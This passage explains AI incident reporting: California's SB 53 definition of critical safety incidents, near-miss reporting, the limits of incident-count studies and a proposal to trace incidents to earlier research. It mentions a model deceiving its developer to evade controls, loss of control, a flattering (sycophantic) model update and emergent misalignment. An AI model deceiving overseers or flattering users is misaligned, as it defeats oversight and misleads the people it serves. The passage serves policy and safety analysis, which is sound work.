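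California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths and injuries caused by losing control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Companies must therefore report some events before anyone is hurt, whereas the EU's definition mainly covers harm that has already happened. New York has adopted California's definition.

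Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect them. These reports would be especially useful for finding mechanism gaps, because a near miss can reveal an unfamiliar process before it injures anyone.

### How far the counts go

The studies by Li, Jiao and their colleagues are reasonable evidence that public reports of harm from AI more often describe misuse or poor deployment than a model's technical failure. They do not measure how many incidents come from mechanism gaps, and the 15% of child-related incidents attributed to model behavior is not an upper limit on the share that do. For example, Jiao and colleagues counted children's overreliance on chatbots as a deployment failure, but some of those cases may have involved psychological effects that nobody had yet studied.

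Researchers may also exclude mechanism gaps before they start counting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* screened 950 incidents and excluded 255 under criteria that ruled out research findings with no deployed system and cases with no actual failure or harm. Those criteria make sense in a study of harm to users, but they would have excluded emergent misalignment, which was discovered in a laboratory.

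A database could address the question more directly by recording the earliest published description of the behavior behind each incident. For OpenAI's flattering update, an editor could cite the 2023 research on sycophancy without seeing the company's files. If an editor found no earlier description, the incident would be a possible mechanism gap, though the editor might have missed the right paper. If the editor did find one, investigators would still have to find out whether anyone at the company had read it.
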